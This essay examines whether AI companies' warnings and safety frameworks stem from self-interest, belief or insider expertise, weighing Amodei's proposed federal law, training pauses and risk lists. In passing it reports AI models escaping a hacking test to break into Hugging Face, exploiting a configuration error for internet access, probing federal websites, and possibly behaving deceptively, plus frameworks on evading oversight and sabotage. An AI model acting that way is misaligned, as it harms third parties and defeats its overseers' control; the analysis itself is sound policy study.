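On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can check it. The government could block a model's training or release. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

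David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks wrote that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they don't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

A simple calculation supports part of the charge. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend 50%.

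Other parts of the plan burden the leading companies most. The company with the best model loses the most by waiting 60 to 90 days to use it for research, and a power to block training most affects whoever trains the strongest models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description better than any startup did. A wait that applies to everyone might still protect a leader's position, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would benefit overall.

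How much the fixed costs would hurt startups depends on where the law sets its threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks complained about an earlier Anthropic draft, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models, a threshold ten times lower than California's. But he allowed that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A higher threshold, or a revenue test like California's, would therefore meet much of his objection. It would also exempt small models, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates, especially when people can download them and strip their safeguards.

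People who want stricter rules made the opposite complaint about the same draft, which became public when Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that stopping a model would have been hard because the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, with the same damage and casualty thresholds as California's law. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so Shoker's example of ordinary military use wouldn't have qualified.

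Anthropic's draft AI bill would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and it wouldn't have required evaluators to have a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft looked like business interests winning out over safety and might make a dangerous model even harder to stop.

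Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law can be expensive for startups and still fail to stop a dangerous model. Such a law would suit large companies quite well. People who support regulation can also distrust the companies' proposals. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

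In response to the October criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would ultimately like. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft suggests that Anthropic would settle for a weak law. Anthropic also told lawmakers that its wording on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

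Anthropic's earlier proposals make this reply more believable. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) asked for narrow preemption and said that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Amodei went further in November, calling for a federal law that is mainly a floor and leaves states free to go beyond it in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of the right to sue.

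A company trying to capture its regulator would want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei's November plan rejects the shield and most of the preemption. OpenAI's legislative proposal fits the accusation of regulatory capture better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the scheme would depend.

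But a company risks little by asking for a strict law when the president opposes one. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, and by early December no new law had followed.

### Why silence might pay

The argument that companies profit from staying silent about AI risks begins with the cost of computing. Only the largest technology companies and investors can fund the training of a frontier model, and they expect a return. A company that gives up profit for the public's sake risks losing its funding to a rival that won't, so the companies that remain at the frontier behave like profit-maximizers, whatever their founders intended. OpenAI's nonprofit board proved to have little power when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was reinstated within days.

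On this view, voluntary safety policies look fragile because the people who wrote them can rewrite them. Self-interest can influence a company without anyone lying. Employees with salaries and shares at stake can learn which questions are unwelcome before a manager tells them, and a company can give an awkward project too little computing time without canceling it.

The argument that self-interest shapes which AI risks companies name is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, when companies answered only to themselves for breaking their own policies. California now requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, though a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes a justification. Commercial pressure can also push companies to fix safety problems that customers notice, such as false answers.

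*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which also counts what companies and universities publish, argues that companies have economic reasons not to study harm from their own products, or not to publicize what they find. A bad result could put off customers or attract a regulator, and disclosing data about how people use the product could expose the company to lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily do the research instead, because only the company holds the full records of how its products behave with real users.

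Critics point out that companies' occasional disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore commercial uses that may do just as much harm. This is roughly what one would expect from self-interested companies, since a report about a fraudster shows the company catching someone else's wrongdoing, while a report about a chatbot that makes teenagers dependent would implicate its own product. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, faced lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later allowed explicit content in romantic role-play with its own bots. Anthropic built a privacy-preserving tool called Clio to study how people use its model, but the tool covered only people who used its app, not businesses that connect to the model directly.

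Some of these examples have innocent explanations. Lawsuits are only allegations, and contracts with business customers may limit what Anthropic can look at. Strauss and colleagues say only that incentives "may" prevent research.

Companies reply that they act at their own expense. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that safety starts with what the companies do themselves and mentioned that OpenAI had recently paused some of its training. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has less choice than it appears to have.

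The remedy for one kind of self-interest can make the other worse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Relying on liability would give companies less reason to lobby for rules that favor them, but it can also discourage them from looking for harm.

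Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, an internal study that predicted the harm helps the plaintiff, so a company may be better off not running the study, unless the court considers that careless. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, removes most of the advantage of not running it. Europe's strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026, and will allow a comparison of the two approaches.

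### When every statement counts as proof

Anyone who holds both versions at once can explain whatever a company does. If Anthropic warns that its models are dangerous, they can say it is advertising them, and if it says the models are safe, they can say it is protecting sales. They can explain support for a strict bill as an attempt to crush startups, and support for a mild one as an attempt to avoid regulation. Because no statement could count against the theory, none can count as evidence for it either.

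Evidence favors one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. Suppose the self-interest theory and the rival theory that companies say what they believe both predict a 50 percent chance that a company will sound the alarm and a 50 percent chance that it will offer reassurance. Hearing an alarm then leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. If the self-interest theory instead predicts an 80 percent chance of alarm in a particular situation, while the rival still predicts 50 percent, an alarm multiplies the odds in favor of the self-interest theory by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), and reassurance multiplies them by 0.4 (20 divided by 50).

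The engineer Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and called publicly for a pause in development. Leaving a company that is about to sell shares looks like a sacrifice, and Coxon's complaint was partly about Anthropic, so the resignation seems to count against the self-interest view. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Messages or payments could in principle prove that, but without such evidence the suggestion only reinterprets a counterexample as support. The Associated Press made the more modest claim that the companies saw the resignation as a chance to promote their own safety work, which they could do without having arranged it.

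Amodei's theory of the Race to the Top has a similar weakness. He takes Anthropic giving up revenue as a sign that it puts its mission first, but he also sees pulling ahead of rivals as serving the mission, because the race works better when Anthropic leads. He acknowledges "a real tension", since a leading company also speeds up the field. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though the value of that commitment depends on what evidence would trigger it.

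If self-interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit the critics' claims too. Venture capitalists like Sacks make their money from startups, and researchers who study security, like Shoker, have a professional interest in getting people to take military AI seriously, but these interests don't make them wrong.

### What each version has to predict

To be testable, each version has to say which dangers a company will stress, to whom and when.

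| | If alarm pays | If silence pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Companies stress extreme future harms that the whole industry shares | Companies say little about present harms that someone could trace to their product |
| Audience | Warnings go mainly to lawmakers, investors and recruits | Reassurance goes mainly to customers, courts and investigators |
| Timing | Warnings get louder before a share offering or a vote on a law | Bad news gets scarcer before a release and after an injury |
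| Evidence against | A company keeps warning after the warnings start to cost it money or influence | A company publishes a damaging finding about a product it is still selling |

The two versions are compatible if they apply to different dangers. Together they predict that a company will call AI in general very dangerous and its own current product acceptably safe. But an honest company might say the same, because future models will be more capable than present ones. If a company's judgment of its product's safety changed with the release schedule while the test results stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence of self-interest.

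Share offerings are also an imperfect test of this view. A prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, will be full of warnings because American securities law punishes companies that leave out important risks. Speeches and essays from the months before a sale are more informative, but other things also change in those months. Amodei attributes his September warning partly to a rapid acceleration in AI since the summer, a period when Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares.

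A better approach is to look at companies that heard the same technical news but had no first share sale ahead of them. Google's parent company and Microsoft have traded on the stock market for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said "there is no path forward without regulation". The prospect of a first share sale can't explain either statement. But both companies sell closed models, so the statements are still consistent with the broader claim that alarm benefits incumbents. Hassabis also endorsed a principle, which restricts a company less than the blocking power Amodei proposed would.

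The audience prediction may be the easiest to check, because companies leave a written record of what they ask for in public and in private. In his September essay, Amodei called for governments and industry to control the pace of AI. At about the same time, Anthropic was privately circulating a bill that would have made it hard for the government to block even one model. That fits the self-interest view, although Cimino said some of the pacing ideas were too new to put into a bill. By the end of November, Amodei had proposed a specific waiting period and a power to block training. If Anthropic's next draft leaves those out, Cimino's explanation will be much harder to accept.

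## The view that belief and expertise came first

People worried about losing control of intelligent machines long before anyone could sell one. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

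Neither man had an AI model to sell or a safety team to fund. Later writers and researchers took up the worry, and some of them founded or joined today's AI companies. If that history is right, the founders had the threat model first and built their companies because of it, and critics who explain a company's threat model by its business have cause and effect reversed.

### What the founders wrote beforehand

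Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis ended with a warning about how much power a superintelligent machine would have. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the next month he asked governments to regulate it. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and didn't launch OpenAI with his co-founders until December.

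In 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described ways a cleaning robot might go wrong. For example, if its owner rewards it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its cameras. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei now cites the paper as an early attempt to deal with AI's risks, and says the lack of easy answers left him with the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all.

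He moved to OpenAI. According to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he was vice president of research there and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety.

These dates rule out the simplest version of the self-interest view, since Altman can't have been protecting OpenAI ten months before it existed. They are less useful for explaining what the founders decided to do about the danger. In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Amodei concluded that the size of the risk depends on who builds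 AI, so careful people should be among the builders. Someone could share their fear but reject both conclusions, and each conclusion gave an ambitious person a reason to build the technology he feared.

Early beliefs also explain only some of the dangers on the companies' lists today. *Concrete Problems* covered accidents and left deliberate abuse, privacy and fairness to others. The thresholds for biological weapons in today's safety frameworks must have come from somewhere else, such as new test results, pressure from governments, or convenience.

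Hiring continued to select for belief after the companies were founded. Someone convinced that nobody can build AI safely is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may prefer an employer that talks about it less. Applicants therefore tend to think that AI is very dangerous and that careful engineers can manage it. Mowshowitz distrusts this combination of beliefs because Anthropic's strategy depends on it, but hiring alone could produce it without anyone changing their mind after joining. In that case, the staff's views would not be the result of bias, though they could still be wrong. Agreement among a thousand Anthropic employees is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand randomly chosen AI researchers, because most people who disagreed would never have joined Anthropic.

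### What insiders see first

Company staff may also disagree with outsiders because they have seen different evidence. They use models months before release and read the logs when a test goes wrong, so they know things that even an outside expert with excellent judgment would not. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra produced such strong results that the company couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

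Suppose an insider and an outsider both think there is a 10 percent chance that the next model can break into well-defended networks by itself. The insider then sees a test result that is ten times as likely if the model can do this as if it can't. The insider's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53 percent, while the outsider's estimate stays at 10 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, and they now disagree without either having a motive to mislead.

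Some problems are visible only to people inside a company. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks labs may need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. An outsider would have difficulty noticing that a company's monitoring is getting worse.

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. One signer wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and added, "We see this directly in our evaluation work." Another signer, John Schulman, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others and has worked for at least three AI companies since. The signers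 gave up little by signing, and the slowdown they had in mind would also apply to their competitors, so the statement is only modest evidence of sincerity. It is better evidence for the expertise argument, because employees of rival companies, who could see different unreleased models, described the same danger.

A security engineer at OpenAI knows more than a doctor about whether Astra can break into a network, but less about what happens to patients who follow a chatbot's advice. If expertise explains which threats people focus on, insiders should talk mostly about loss of control and misuse, and outsiders mostly about deployment harms. The self-interest view predicts the same pattern, so finding it would not help decide between the two explanations.

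One way to tell whether insiders' worry comes from expertise or organizational interest is to give outsiders access to the models. If insiders are more worried because they know more, outsiders who run the same tests should become more worried too. There is some evidence that they do. Liu (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity test and may have behaved deceptively. The institute sells no models, but it gains attention and money when cyberattacks rank high among the dangers. Giving a hospital or a consumer group the same access would be a better test.

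### OpenAI's two pauses

People who think the companies are sincere usually point to what they have given up, since issuing warnings takes little sacrifice. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

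The Astra results were one reason. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had chosen the company as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI said its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing more capable models.

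The published information about the burden on OpenAI is incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Altman said that OpenAI would still release new models soon but the pause would affect later ones.

Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. If the pause delayed all later growth by two weeks, each quarter's revenue would be lower by about two thirteenths of that $1 billion increase, which is roughly $150 million, or 2 percent. The loss could be smaller, because some growth comes from selling existing models to more customers, or larger if customers left for a faster rival. The timing was also awkward, because investors were already disappointed that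 OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

But OpenAI may not have had much choice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and California law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Continuing could have brought a penalty, and a second break-in would have been much harder to defend in court than the first. OpenAI wrote that commitment before the law existed, so the commitment is probably better evidence of sincerity than the pause.

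Others doubted that the pause meant much. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy center at Cambridge University, described OpenAI's statement as "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Some internet users quoted by Liu wondered whether other labs would start citing safety when they stopped training runs that had simply gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned. The report could settle the question if it includes evidence that the run was going well when the company stopped it.

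OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training restarted on October 1 after 11 days, which means the pause began on September 20. The pause became public around September 25. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

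If Radar Digital's count is right, OpenAI stopped training about five days before it told the public, which a company that only wanted publicity wouldn't do. The announcement may still have been damage control, since it followed the bad news so closely. Lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, but President Trump said that week that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI couldn't count on a political reward. The company said it expected to pause again as new problems came up.

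### Anthropic's delay

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's control. This poses a problem for the view that founding beliefs explain how a company behaves, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, yet OpenAI was now the one slowing down.

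On November 30, Anthropic said that it was slowing down too (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large collection of text and other data. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

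Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

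Lifland's estimate measures how much safer the delay makes the world. A small effect on safety doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, because a company can lose a lot of money on a precaution that achieves very little. But it does suggest that the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because a company loses little ground to its rivals if its research barely slows down. Three days is about 3 percent of a three-month lead. The commercial cost is probably somewhere in between, since Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six weeks longer.

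Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, with a delay of about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

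The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Dario Amodei's offer to slow AI development is nowhere near enough. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he concludes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more generous and pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could be the bigger sacrifice if they stay there.

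### Refusing unrestricted military use

Anthropic took a larger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 it won a defense contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't give up its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Amodei said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without people.

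The contract was a small loss. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, according to Liu, so even the full $200 million would have been less than 2 percent of that quarter's revenue. But when Amodei decided to refuse, he knew that officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could cost it business with defense contractors. They carried out the threat after the company refused.

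Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Its app went to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and the refusal probably helped it recruit people who don't want to work on weapons. But neither benefit was certain in advance, and a company interested only in money would probably have taken the deal. The refusal also counts against Sarah Shoker's suspicion that AI companies would rather not discuss military AI, at least in Anthropic's case. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because a company can have firm principles about how customers use a model and still underestimate what the model might do by itself.

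### Sincere people with something to lose

Amodei and Lifland both take loss of control seriously, but they disagree about whether a company can keep building AI. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would also be necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

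Lifland's view implies that Anthropic should stop its main work, while Amodei's implies that it should continue more carefully. Self-interest would influence a sincere person most on this kind of question. It could make the arguments for continuing a little more convincing to Amodei than they would be if he worked elsewhere, without leading him to invent or hide a danger. Graham Allison described the same tendency in career officials.

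Amodei could still be right. He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that a pause would delay medical advances, and outsiders can judge both arguments without knowing who employs him. Lifland also has a stake, since his organization exists to study rapid and dangerous AI progress.

### Separating belief from interest

The founders' early writing is useful, but it comes from a biased sample. Looking only at today's AI founders leaves out people who were just as worried about AI but never started a company. A better study would follow people who joined an AI company without strong views about AI's dangers, and compare them with friends who took other jobs. If only those who joined came to share the company's threat model within a few years, something about working there changed their minds. The study would also need to check whether they had seen evidence that their friends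 hadn't.

Comparing the remedies people propose, as well as their fears, would help. Suppose a researcher called for a halt in 2014, joined a lab, and now thinks that careful monitoring is enough. The researcher still has the same fear but now favors a remedy that suits the employer better, and ought to be able to say what evidence justified the change.

People who leave an AI company no longer have a salary there to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five others wrote a July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). His fear evidently didn't depend on working at OpenAI. But people who leave are often the ones who disagreed most, and Kokotajlo now works for the AI Futures Project, which has its own reasons to take fast progress seriously. Someone who left to look after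 a parent or teach physics and still described the danger the same way would be a more convincing witness.

A company's sacrifice is stronger evidence of belief the more the company expected to lose when it acted, minus what it expected to gain. By that standard, the Pentagon refusal is stronger evidence than either company's training delays, because the threat was explicit and the benefits were uncertain. OpenAI's August pause is weaker evidence because its own framework, and probably the law, required it. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to judge until its next model comes out and customers have had a chance to go elsewhere. The best evidence would be a company that shelved a profitable model for a year, told only its regulator, and let a rival take its customers.

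## Do companies in different positions name different risks?

Companies rarely turn down contracts or delay models, but every large developer has to decide which dangers its safety framework will cover. If organizational interest drives that decision, companies with different businesses should produce different lists. The lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are very similar, even though their businesses differ. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, and Meta has also given many models away. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is part of the social network X.

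### What five companies track

All five companies have listed biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ more over dangers that come from the AI itself. Anthropic (2026) has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Its rewritten policy calls for risk reports that cover every model it has deployed.

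Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the first level for loss of control when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that it might undermine human control. Two higher levels cover AI research. A model reaches the top one when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats automated research as one route to losing control, because new abilities might appear faster than Meta could test for them.

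OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the dangers the company chose for itself, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with California law and the EU code, adds manipulation and a broader category for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The company calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its own list in 2025, so manipulation is probably on the newer list because regulators put it there.

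xAI's list grew in the same way. In December 2025, xAI (2025) discussed two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. By the end of June, xAI (2026) had four, and a footnote credits the EU code. Manipulation is one of them, but xAI explains at some length what it does about the other three and has no such passage on manipulation.

The table compares the five companies with the EU code. Anthropic's entries for cyberattacks and manipulation come from a December 2025 count by METR, which used an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

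| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds | On the 2025 list | Sabotage and risk reports | Threshold | Not on the 2025 list |
| OpenAI | Risk tiers | Risk tiers | Risk tiers, mostly exploratory | Tracked as self-improvement | Named, without tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds | Threshold | Lower-level threshold | Two thresholds | Exploratory threshold |
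| Meta | Threat scenarios | Threat scenarios | Threat scenarios | Part of loss of control | Not one of its three areas |
| xAI | Benchmarks | Benchmarks | Benchmarks | Not a named area | Named, without its own section |
| EU code | Required | Required | Required | Not a separate category | Required |

Meta is the only one of the five companies that refused to sign the EU code, and the only one whose current framework clearly leaves manipulation out of its main areas. The EU code is the simpler explanation for this difference, although one company's refusal is weak evidence. Meta's business depends on holding people's attention, which could give it a reason to avoid a threshold for changing their beliefs and behavior, but Google also sells advertising and has such a threshold.

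Meta does track the risk of AI running scams on a huge scale, including through software that creates and manages tens of thousands of realistic social media accounts. Fake accounts hurt Meta's own networks, and its staff have years of experience dealing with such accounts, so organizational interest and expertise would each lead Meta to track this risk.

It is harder to explain by self-interest why companies treat automated AI research as a risk. Four of the five track it, even though the EU code doesn't make it a separate category and it is what they most want to use their models for. Google's thresholds call for safeguards when its own staff use a model with this capability in high-risk ways, which could slow the company's research. But they don't require these safeguards for further development, which limits how much Google gives up.

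The clearest differences appear among companies further from the frontier. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework, as METR summarizes it, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A bank that buys a model from Cohere could face a lawsuit if the model rejects borrowers because of their race, so Cohere has a commercial reason to worry about discrimination. But a company with less powerful models may also be right to worry less about catastrophes.

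### What a panel of experts would add

The five companies could agree because they are all right, or because they all overlook the same risks. Comparing their views with those of people who mostly don't build frontier models can help tell which.

In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged how severe each harm was likely to be over the next five years if governments and companies took no new measures, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

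Two risks tied for first at 3.49. One was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and copying itself. The other was competition that pushes companies and states to release unsafe systems. Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information completed the top five.

The frameworks cover dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks in detail, but false information only in part. For example, OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, but it wouldn't include a chatbot that confidently gives millions of people wrong answers.

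None of the five companies treats competition or concentration of power as a separate risk area. Under Google's framework, competition can even be a reason to accept more risk. When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, since the release would then add less danger. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is roughly what the experts were worried about.

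Self-interest could explain companies' silence about concentration of power, because the obvious remedies would shrink the leading AI companies or put them under closer control. A more innocent explanation is that capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and no test of a model will show how much power its owner has. Even so, a company that took the problem seriously could disclose who is allowed to use its strongest unreleased model and for what purposes.

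The panel's ranking is more useful than its probabilities. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 percent from dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent from competition. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy, so panelists may have had very different events in mind. They also gave all 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even after practical countermeasures, which suggests that they gave high numbers readily. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

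In a follow-up, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which of the 24 risks large companies acknowledge in public. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the risks, and had people check the results. Almost no company mentioned concentration of power, competition or dangerous capabilities.

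Most of those 200 companies don't develop frontier AI, and a supermarket, for example, has no obvious reason to hide the power of AI developers. So a developer's silence about concentration of power is weak evidence that it is protecting itself.

The same study complicates the charge that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to distract people from present harms. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares weren't publicly traded. Annual reports are also written for investors, who will want to know about lawsuits over discrimination. A company may well tell its shareholders about different dangers than it tells people who follow AI safety, and it could be honest with both.

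### What companies and universities study

A company's research can also show which risks it takes seriously. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

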